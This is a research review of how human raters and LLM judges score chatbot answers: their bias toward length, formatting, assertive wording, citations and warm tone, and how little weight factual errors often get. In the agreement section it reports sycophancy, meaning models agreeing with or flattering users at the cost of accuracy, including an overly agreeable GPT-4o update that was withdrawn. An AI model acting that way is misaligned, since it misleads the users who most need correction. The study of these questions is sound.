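Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard inside a chat application. Users talk to a model of their choice, and the application sometimes shows them a second, anonymous answer beside the first and asks which they prefer. Most of the questions are everyday ones, while coding makes up 12.4% of all questions and reasoning problems 4.0%.

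In the raw votes, raters strongly favoured longer answers. When the left-hand answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right-hand one, it won 20% of comparisons, and when it was 2,000 tokens longer, it won 67%. If the side of the screen makes no difference, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. These percentages don't account for which model wrote which answer, so they combine raters' preference for length with their preference for models that happen to write long answers.

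Scale AI therefore added length, formatting and loading time to its Bradley-Terry regression, and found that all three were associated with more wins. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell the most when Scale AI controlled for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Controlling for formatting raised OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. Scale AI had shown o3's output as it came from OpenAI's API, often without headings or lists, and users had apparently rated it lower because it looked plain.

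The result for loading time is odd, since people usually dislike waiting. Scale AI suggests that users take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but adds that some feature missing from the regression might explain the result. By contrast, *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French government's comparison site, warns that slow answers may lose votes whatever their content. Neither source backs its view with an experiment. Loading time can also reflect quality, because models that reason at length before answering are slower and sometimes better. In Scale AI's data, the "thinking" versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult questions, though not consistently on easier ones. Controlling for loading time moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th, which may have removed some credit it deserved.

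### A null result

Not every group of raters favours longer answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had workers on Mechanical Turk compare 500 pairs of answers, with four workers judging each pair. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and they had almost the same number of distinct words (37.8 and 37.7). When other workers scored the answers one at a time on a seven-point scale, the scores didn't rise with length either. Answers scored 3 averaged 49.7 words, and answers scored 7 averaged 48.3.

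This result probably isn't due to having too few judgments. Suppose the difference in length between paired answers had a standard deviation of 30 words. If the workers had given length a weight of 0.25 per standard deviation, roughly Arena's figure, the preferred answers would have been about 4 words longer on average than the rejected ones (30 × 0.25 / 2). About 1,800 comparisons should have been enough to detect that difference.

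However, the answers were unusual because one small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote all of them, with a limit of 128 tokens each. The limit ruled out the long, elaborate answers that do well on Arena, and some of the longest ones may have ended mid-sentence. People may also have wanted more detail on some questions and less on others, and these differences would cancel out in the averages. Bansal and colleagues say their result doesn't mean people never prefer longer answers.

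### Information and wordiness

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. They divide the quality a judge sees in an answer into two parts. "Desirability" is how acceptable the answer is regardless of length, and depends on things like correctness, consistency and politeness. "Information mass" is how much information the answer contains, which they estimate by conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the question. Repeating a paragraph adds words but hardly any entropy, because the reader has already seen it.

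Their main judge was GPT-4, so most of their results concern an LLM judge and not people. GPT-4 also wrote the answers. When the researchers pasted the same answer three times over, it lost to the ordinary answer more often than it won. An answer full of broad, unrelated detail lost by a wide margin. But when they asked for a detailed answer, it beat the ordinary one, which in turn beat a concise version. GPT-4 evidently favored longer answers only when the extra words added content.

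The researchers also had people judge some of the answers against a reference answer by GPT-4. They then repeated the comparison with new reference answers whose lengths fell in the same 200-word range as the answer being tested. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each kind of answer won with human judges.

| Type of answer | Ordinary reference | Reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|
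| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

Matching the lengths brought both figures closer to 50%, so length, or what the extra length contained, accounted for part of the human preference. The concise answers still lost most of the time, perhaps because they were shorter than their references even within the same band, or because they left out something that a reference of similar length included.

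An invented statistic adds to a text's information mass just as a real one does, because both make the text less predictable. Hu and colleagues count correctness under desirability, but they define desirability by whether the judge accepts the answer, so an error lowers it only if the judge notices. A person who rewards information may therefore be rewarding false information. The study's human results are win rates, which can't show how often that happens.

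### Why the findings conflict

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that length correlated with scores more strongly than any other text feature in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people scored answers from 21 models. Those answers were very short, with a median of 57 words. Several studies with longer answers report a weaker link between length and ratings. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a weak tendency for people to choose the longer answer, in data where answers ran to almost 11,000 characters. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) estimated the effects of formatting, length and language together, using about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. Many of the associations overlapped, and those with bold type and a varied vocabulary were more stable than the one with length.

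Diminishing returns to length could produce this pattern. On Arena's relative scale, adding 50 words to a 57-word answer makes a difference of 0.30, while adding them to a 500-word answer makes a difference of 0.05. If raters respond to relative length, a researcher who counts words will find a large effect in a collection of short answers and almost none in a collection of long ones, even though the raters behave the same way in both. The first extra sentences plausibly matter most, because a very short answer may be a refusal or a failure. Chen, Zheng and Zhu had to discard 670 answers of fewer than three words, most of them from one model, and length may still have helped raters tell real attempts from poor ones among the short answers that remained.

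Some results don't fit this explanation. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with some of the same participants, the baseline answer had about 880 characters (roughly 150 words), and an extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57 in one analysis. Scale AI's users favoured the longer answer even when the gap was 2,000 tokens. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which examined votes on answers to research questions, a difference in length was associated with a 21.4% change in win rate, more than any of the citation features. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, the winning answers to clinical questions were longer than the losing ones. Long answers can therefore still gain from being longer. A proper test of diminishing returns would use one group of raters and one set of models to measure the effect of doubling an answer that starts at 50, 200 or 800 words.

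The choice of which answers to compare also matters, and the evidence for this is more direct. Chen, Zheng and Zhu controlled for the prompt and the model, and found that an extra standard deviation of length went with 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. The figure was only 1.84 between two answers from the same model to the same prompt. Two attempts by the same model probably differ less in how well they handle the question, which would explain the smaller figure. Bansal and colleagues also compared answers from a single model and found no effect.

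The comparison isn't perfect, because Bansal and colleagues also used different raters, a weaker model and a strict length limit. But the direction is the same in both datasets, which suggests that a good part of the weight on length reflects other differences between models that correlate with length. The remaining 1.84 points could reflect a preference for length itself or for content that a model included in one attempt and left out of the other.

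Arena's decision to treat search separately is good evidence that the weight raters give to style depends on the task, because the same site collected both kinds of vote. People may want a search answer to state a fact and point to its source, but want an essay to be longer. Differences between groups of raters are harder to establish, because the groups studied also asked different questions and saw different models. The PRISM participants were crowdworkers, Scale AI's users were mostly graduates with a median age of 31, and the French votes came from a public service. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that individuals within PRISM differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, so different raters could produce a different average.

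Studies probably disagree about formatting partly because they included different features in their analyses. Bold type had the smallest weight of the formatting features on Arena in 2024 but was one of the two most stable cues in the French votes. The French analysis included readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, which Arena's did not, and it covered different models and a different language.

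### When length is a useful cue

Length is a valid cue when a good answer needs several parts and shorter answers tend to leave some out. Someone who asks how to jump-start a car needs to know the order of the clamps and where to attach the last one, and a two-line answer will probably omit something. Length is a poor cue when a sentence is enough, as with the cake pans, or when writers pad their answers with repetition. In one example from Hu and colleagues, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one. The validity of length therefore depends on the question and on who or what wrote the answer, so a rater who always gives it the same weight will sometimes be wrong.

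Two comparisons used together can show whether a rater wants length or content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applied them to four LLM judges. The first paired an answer with a longer version that added nothing useful, and the second paired a complete answer with a version that had part of it cut off. A judge that wanted either length or content would choose the complete answer, so the second comparison cannot tell them apart on its own. All four judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but three also leaned towards the padded version, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. The fourth, Claude, leaned slightly against it, at −0.12.

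The same test would work with people, and a third comparison would make it stricter.

| Choice | A rater who wants length picks | A rater who wants content picks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answer or cut version | Complete answer | Complete answer |
| Original or padded version | Padded version | Original, or neither |
| Short complete answer or long incomplete one | Long answer | Short answer |

A bias towards length is harder to separate from a preference for quality when a model rewrites an answer to a new length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people judge pairs again after reversing which answer was longer, but the new answers could also differ in substance, and its analysis doesn't separate the two effects.

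These comparisons show how much weight a rater gives to length. Measuring how well length predicts quality still requires ordinary answers that someone has checked independently, and raters may give length too little weight. In the original pairs in *JudgmentBench*, one answer was better by design, and it was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. People chose the better answer in only 66.9% of their judgments, so always choosing the longer answer would have been more accurate on these pairs.

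## Do confident wording, citations and agreement win ratings?

Raters mark down answers that express doubt and often prefer answers that agree with the user. Citations win votes on a public comparison site, but researchers judging scientific answers don't rate an answer higher just because it has more of them. Several studies of confident wording also checked which answers were correct, so we can compare how much confident wording sways raters with how well it predicts correctness. Studies of citations and agreement mostly measure what raters reward.

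### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. They had five models write product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions, with hidden instructions about style. One instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and another to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic well. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction.

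The models produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored them for overall quality, a second marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
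|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, while the researchers found more. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught only about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented something in the user's request. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but these were evidently not enough. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors they reported.

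The researchers' figures come from few answers. If they divided the 300 evenly, they checked about 60 for each instruction, so 24.6% represents roughly 14 answers and 12.5% roughly 6. That difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that assertive answers contained more errors. There is stronger evidence that crowdworkers missed more of the errors in assertive answers, because they reported errors two-thirds less often in the assertive versions than in the cautious ones, while the researchers found them no less often.

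In this experiment too, the assertive and cautious answers differed in content as well as tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The assertive answers may also have contained errors that were harder to spot. A stricter test would change only phrases such as "I'm certain" and leave every claim as it was.

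Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which influenced the other. Hosking and colleagues also sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. This suggests a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer affects their ratings of separate qualities such as accuracy.

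### Raters penalise doubt more than they reward certainty

Raters seem to prefer answers that don't state how certain they are. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets behind an open-source reward model for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Both were slightly less common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, plain answers did slightly better than answers with either kind of expression.

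These differences are small, and the comparison doesn't control for correctness or length. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so some of the choices may not have come from people. The result still fits another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, in which 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty or was a plain "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. People apparently take a plain statement as a confident one, so adding "I'm certain" does little to increase their reliance on the answer.

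Whether this is a mistake depends on how often plain and hedged answers are right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports accuracy by wording for two models that used a particular question-answering method.

| Wording of the answer | Qwen: correct | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
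| None of these | 58.7% | 61.1% |

The wording was informative here, but plain answers were right much less often than openly confident ones. Someone who trusted both equally would trust the plain answers too much, and 67% of Qwen's answers were plain. Zhou and colleagues found a weaker relationship between wording and accuracy when they prompted nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed uncertainty and 25% for guessing.

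Hedges that models add without being asked are even less informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.18 between hedging and being wrong, which makes hedging a weak sign of error. A rater who relied on hedges to find errors would miss the three-quarters of wrong answers that contained none.

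The models also rarely said when they were guessing what a question meant. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, so a model that answered had to choose a meaning. Only 27 of 471 such answers stated the assumption or pointed out the missing context before answering.

Marking down a hedged answer is often reasonable if the alternative is correct. It is less reasonable when both answers are wrong, because the hedge at least warns the user. A preference rating doesn't distinguish these cases, so it counts against the hedged answer even if its doubt was justified.

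### How wording and length affect trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read an AI's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. They measured how well people separated right from wrong answers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 with ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

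In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording of the model's confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. More confident wording and longer explanations both raised people's confidence. But the extra length didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the confidence wording.

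This is clearer evidence about the effect of length than Arena votes can provide, because the longer explanations defended the same answers as the shorter ones. But the extra sentences also added reasons, and people may have been swayed more by the reasons than by the length. The researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50 to 63% of the time, so people would probably be less overconfident on easier questions.

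In the second experiment, the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, so it was useless as a cue to correctness. They then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So it is sensible to give weight to expressed confidence if the model expresses it accurately.

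More recent experiments also show that people respond to hedges, though the effect on their decisions varies. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong, and people accepted 34% of those turns, down from 59%. When the researchers used the AI's own uncertainty to place the hedges, 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones were hedged, and the changes in acceptance were not statistically significant. This may be because of the hedges on correct turns, the small number of turns, or both.

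A hedge can also help people while making the answer less appealing. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges in search answers made users' own answers more accurate, but also made users less confident in the model and less willing to act on its answers. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on those ratings. If users had voted according to their confidence in the model, they would have voted against the answers with first-person hedges, even though those helped them more.

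People can learn how far to trust a model's wording when they get feedback. Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds in which they saw whether each decision to rely on the AI was right. When the AI sounded certain only about correct answers and doubtful only about wrong ones, people soon learned to follow the wording almost perfectly. In another version, the AI confidently gave five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and participants' accuracy in the remaining rounds was only 86%, even though the wording was by then fully reliable. When the AI instead expressed doubt about five correct answers, accuracy in the later rounds was 98%. Without such feedback, raters of AI answers have little chance to learn when to trust the wording.

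### Citations on a public site

If answers with citations were more often correct, a citation could be a useful cue even for a rater who never opens it. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on a separate question, whether people reward citations, in *Search Arena*, named after a version of Arena for models that search the web. They collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks and added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry regression. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, compared with 0.334 for length. If each weight is again the effect of one standard deviation, an answer with one standard deviation more citations beats an equally strong rival about 55% of the time.

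The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the sources supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the web page cited for it, and labelled the citation as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Human experts checked some of the labels. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect.

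The two positive weights are almost the same, which suggests that users rewarded the presence of a citation rather than what the source said. However, the citation weights don't appear to be adjusted for length. Longer answers have room for more citations of both kinds, so users may have partly been rewarding length or content. That would weaken the claim that citations themselves win votes, but it would not show that users noticed which citations were irrelevant.

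The type of source mattered a little. With the number of citations held fixed, links to technology sites, community blogs and social media had weights between 0.057 and 0.073, while links to Wikipedia had a weight of −0.071. This doesn't necessarily mean that users trust social media more, because when Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers that cited Wikipedia, they found articles that were too broad for the question or out of date. One user who wanted sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports section.

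### Citations judged by researchers

Results differed when researchers judged scientific answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers voted on answers to scientific questions, and 169 from ResearchQA, which used 31 PhD-level raters. Raters in both had access to the cited sources. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

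| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | – | −10.1 |
| Content missing from the rival answer | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

The large effect of length mentioned earlier comes from the ResearchQA comparisons, which are few and involve only two models. In the much larger SciArena collection, length had no clear effect once the analysis accounted for the other features. The benefit of varied sources in SciArena is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5 points.

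The regression measures variety as the entropy of an answer's sources, which is high when the answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. If eight citations point to eight different papers, the entropy is 3 bits. If seven point to one paper and the eighth to another, it is 0.54 bits. Because the regression holds variety fixed, the penalty on the number of citations mostly describes what happens when an answer cites the same sources again. The researchers' votes therefore don't show that they dislike additional sources.

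Search Arena's citation weight doesn't hold variety fixed, so it includes any credit for new sources. Adding the two effects from the researchers' votes gives a rough comparison. An answer one standard deviation higher in both citations and variety would lose 1.7 points in SciArena (−3.5 + 1.8) but gain 5.2 in ResearchQA (−6.5 + 11.7). So the public and the researchers may disagree less than the headline results suggest.

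### Do expertise and access to sources explain the difference?

Expertise could explain some of the remaining difference. A researcher who knows the field may recognise that a string of citations after an obvious statement adds nothing, or that a famous paper cited in an answer is about something else. Someone asking a search engine about an unfamiliar topic is less able to judge the citations and may reasonably take one as a sign that the model looked something up.

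Access to the sources alone is a less convincing explanation. Visitors to a web-search site can usually open links too, and neither analysis measured whether raters did so. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* also reports results from four LLM judges that were given the same pairs but couldn't read the sources. Two of them still penalised extra citations in SciArena. One more standard deviation of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained to judge answers, and by 2.1 points with Llama. Gemma and Qwen showed no clear effect.

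The tasks also differed. In SciArena, both models worked from the same retrieved papers, so an extra citation didn't mean that the model had found more. In Search Arena, the models did their own searches, and those that retrieved more pages also tended to cite more, so users may have been rewarding better research. Separating these explanations would require showing the same pairs of answers to researchers and to the public, with half of each group unable to open the sources.

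The LLM judges were not a good substitute for the researchers in other respects. In SciArena, all four gave more weight to varied sources, between 5.2 and 7.5 points, and three favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points when the researchers had no clear preference. In ResearchQA, people strongly penalised citations that didn't match the reference list, which an attentive reader can notice without access to the papers, but the LLM judges showed no comparable penalty.

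The LLM judges were sensitive to how the references looked, but not in proportion to how serious the errors were. When the researchers deliberately changed the publication years or scrambled the words in titles, the judges' preference for an answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong years in the past reduced it more than years in the future, even though a future publication date is an obvious error. Swapping the web addresses between references, which would send a reader to the wrong paper, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points.

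Neither study measured whether answers with more citations were more often correct, so we don't know whether citation count predicts correctness in these answers. Miroyan and colleagues' labels come closer, but they only show whether a page supports a claim, which could still be false.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined why crowdworkers had preferred some answers to others in Anthropic's helpfulness data, which Bai and colleagues had collected. Sharma's team had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used regression to estimate how much weight the crowdworkers, taken together, gave each feature.

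The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, almost the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%). No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also increased an answer's chance of winning. But GPT-4 judged truthfulness from the text, so an error that fooled both GPT-4 and the crowdworkers would not have been counted as an error.

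In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers would choose agreement over accuracy. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. The researchers had used a reward model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing answer. Five people judged each pair without internet access.

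The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement, and the experiment measured how often a persuasive false answer misleads outsiders. The answers that agreed with the misconceptions were also selected much more carefully than ordinary ones, so the crowdworkers probably made more errors than they would in everyday rating.

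Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, so agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong. A study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem. To distinguish the two, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgments matched the majority human label on 92% of test items.

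They applied the grader to Anthropic's data, to Arena votes and to Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries compared answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
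| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Sharma and colleagues' finding in the same dataset may therefore partly reflect a preference for answers that were right to agree with the user. Their regression controlled for truthfulness, but only as well as GPT-4 could judge it.

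The Arena results are the worrying ones because voters there favoured agreement most when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, for example when someone in the wrong might be asking for support in a dispute. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in Anthropic's data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. A personal interest in being right could explain the difference. But the questions and models also differed, and the comparison doesn't control for length or tone, so the agreeable answers may have won for other reasons. A direct test would have the person who made a claim and an uninvolved rater judge the same two answers.

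How well agreement indicates accuracy depends on how often users are right. Suppose users make 100 claims and 80 are correct. A model that always agrees will be right 80 times, so an outsider who cannot check the claims has good reason to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. For the users themselves, the agreement is no evidence, because the model would have agreed with any claim. All 20 of its errors also go to users who needed correcting. This problem has occurred outside experiments too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too agreeable.

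### Warm and enthusiastic tone

Enthusiasm can also make an answer more appealing, even when the answer doesn't agree with the user on the facts. When Arena added tone to its style controls in 2025, it published win rates for answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had classified by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative.

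These win rates don't show how much of the advantage comes from tone itself. Arena reports that a positive tone also had a strong positive effect in a regression, but the only other style feature was emoji, so the regression didn't adjust for length or formatting. Arena also acknowledges that answers with a positive tone may tend to be better. None of these results shows whether enthusiastic answers are more or less accurate.

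Raters don't always want warmth, either. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that many of these votes came from users who had asked the chatbot to make fun of them, so a harsh answer followed their instructions better than a polite one would have.

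## How much does being correct count next to surface cues?

Raters usually give correctness more weight than style when they can see that an answer is wrong. But they miss many errors, and they can penalize a correct answer more for being short than a longer answer for being false. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers made answers worse in known ways. The rest comes from ordinary votes on answers that a language model graded afterwards. Those votes show what raters reward, but nobody independently checked whether the answers were correct.

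### Planted errors

Wu and Aji started with correct, fluent answers of about 100 words, then made versions with factual errors, versions in a language learner's English, and versions about half as long. Crowdworkers, experts, GPT-4 and an early Claude model compared the versions in pairs. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

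| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, in an intermediate learner's English | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

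Among crowdworkers, several major errors lowered an answer's rating by 66 points, and being short lowered it by 121. At those ratings, a correct full-length answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time, but would beat a correct short one 67% of the time. Among experts, several major errors lowered the rating by 270 points, which implies an 83% win rate for the correct answer, while poor English lowered it by only 54. Wu and Aji concluded that raters favour false answers over short or ungrammatical ones, but among the experts this was true only of answers with a single minor error.

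The two LLM judges penalised major errors heavily, but penalised poor English even more. GPT-4 took off 621 points for several major errors and 711 for an intermediate learner's English.

These figures are best compared within a column. The crowdworkers' ratings all lie close together, as happens when raters choose erratically, so a small penalty may partly reflect inconsistency. Brevity is only partly a surface cue, because an answer half as long usually leaves something out.

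Wu and Aji then had the judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This improved the LLM judges' evaluations, especially of accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers more likely missed the errors than forgave them for the sake of a fuller answer, since errors they had noticed should have lowered their ratings when they were asked directly about accuracy.

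### Errors in ordinary votes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make by themselves. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied models' own errors using about 5,200 votes from an early Arena dataset. They had GPT-4-Turbo grade the answers on a long list of properties and count the minor, moderate and severe errors in each. They then used a regression to estimate how often an answer would win if it had fewer errors of one severity than the other answer but was otherwise equal.

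| Fewer errors of this severity | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |

Voters gave almost no weight to minor and moderate errors. Their figure for severe errors is close to the 59% implied by the crowdworkers' ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment, although the two studies define severity differently.

The comparison favors GPT-4-Turbo, which both found the errors and acted as the judge. It probably overlooked the same errors in both roles, so its judgments were bound to fit its own error counts well. When four of the researchers checked its error annotations, they agreed with 85.1% of them.

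How much errors mattered also depended on the kind of question. When voters asked knowledge questions, they rewarded freedom from severe errors most, ahead of length. When they asked for advice, the top three properties were rich information, length and good formatting. Voters can often recognise or look up the answer to a factual question, while an error in advice may not show until someone follows it.

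### What HUMAINE adds

A larger, newer dataset gives a more favourable picture of raters. It comes from HUMAINE, a comparison project run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. As Petrova, Gordon and Blindow describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), paid participants in the UK and US choose a topic and talk to two unnamed models side by side, sending each message to both. After at least three exchanges, they say which model did better on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and which won overall, with ties allowed on each.

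Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers data through June 2026, including 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner. Its main analysis measures how much an answer's odds of winning improve when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, and reports the results as odds ratios. Two evenly matched answers have odds of 1 to 1, so an odds ratio of 1.49 raises one answer's odds to 1.49 to 1, a win rate of 1.49 / 2.49, or 60%. The table gives the win rates in brackets.

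| Feature | All models pooled | Controlling for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Goal achievement | 1.49 (60%) | 1.28 (56%) |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 (57%) | 1.12 (53%) |
| Verbosity | 0.94 (48%) | 0.96 (49%) |

In the pooled column, wins that come from a model's better content can be counted as an effect of flattery, so the second column controls for each model's general strength, as Arena's style control does.

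Odds ratios multiply, so their effects are easier to compare as logarithms, which add. The adjustment lowers the odds ratio for sycophancy from 1.33 to 1.12, and its logarithm from 0.285 to 0.113. This removes about 60% of the pooled effect, so anyone who relied on the pooled figure would overestimate the reward for flattery by a factor of 2.5. The logarithm for goal achievement falls less, from 0.399 to 0.247. On this scale, the effect of goal achievement is 1.4 times that of sycophancy in the pooled votes and 2.2 times after the adjustment.

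Prolific attributes the inflation to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but this seems backwards. Weak models lose more often, so if they were the more sycophantic ones, pooling would understate how much sycophancy helps an answer win. Unless the two analyses differed in some other way, the more sycophantic answers must have tended to come from models that were winning for other reasons.

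The adjusted figures may also be too low, because if a model is flattering or good at achieving users' goals in every conversation, the strength term absorbs the resulting gain.

### Is goal achievement the same as being correct?

None of these figures measures correctness. A language model scored the features, and the scale in the original HUMAINE paper rates whether users got what they wanted. A score of 4 out of 5 means the AI clearly accomplished the user's stated goal, and a 5 means it went beyond the request. A conversation could count as a success even if the user asked about a drug and left satisfied with a confidently stated wrong dose. Petrova and colleagues report that 92.6% of conversations scored 4 or 5, so the differences on that scale are mostly between doing what the user asked and doing more. The lack of a fact check is a serious gap because about 72% of the conversations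 were requests for information and 13% concerned health.

The scoring may also explain why verbosity slightly lowers an answer's chances in HUMAINE, while length had the largest weight of the style features on Arena. Arena counted tokens, whereas HUMAINE's verbosity score comes from a language model, which may mark an answer as verbose only if it uses more words than it needs. Prolific says that long answers win when they are long because they are complete. The two results could both be right if voters reward fuller answers and dislike padding.

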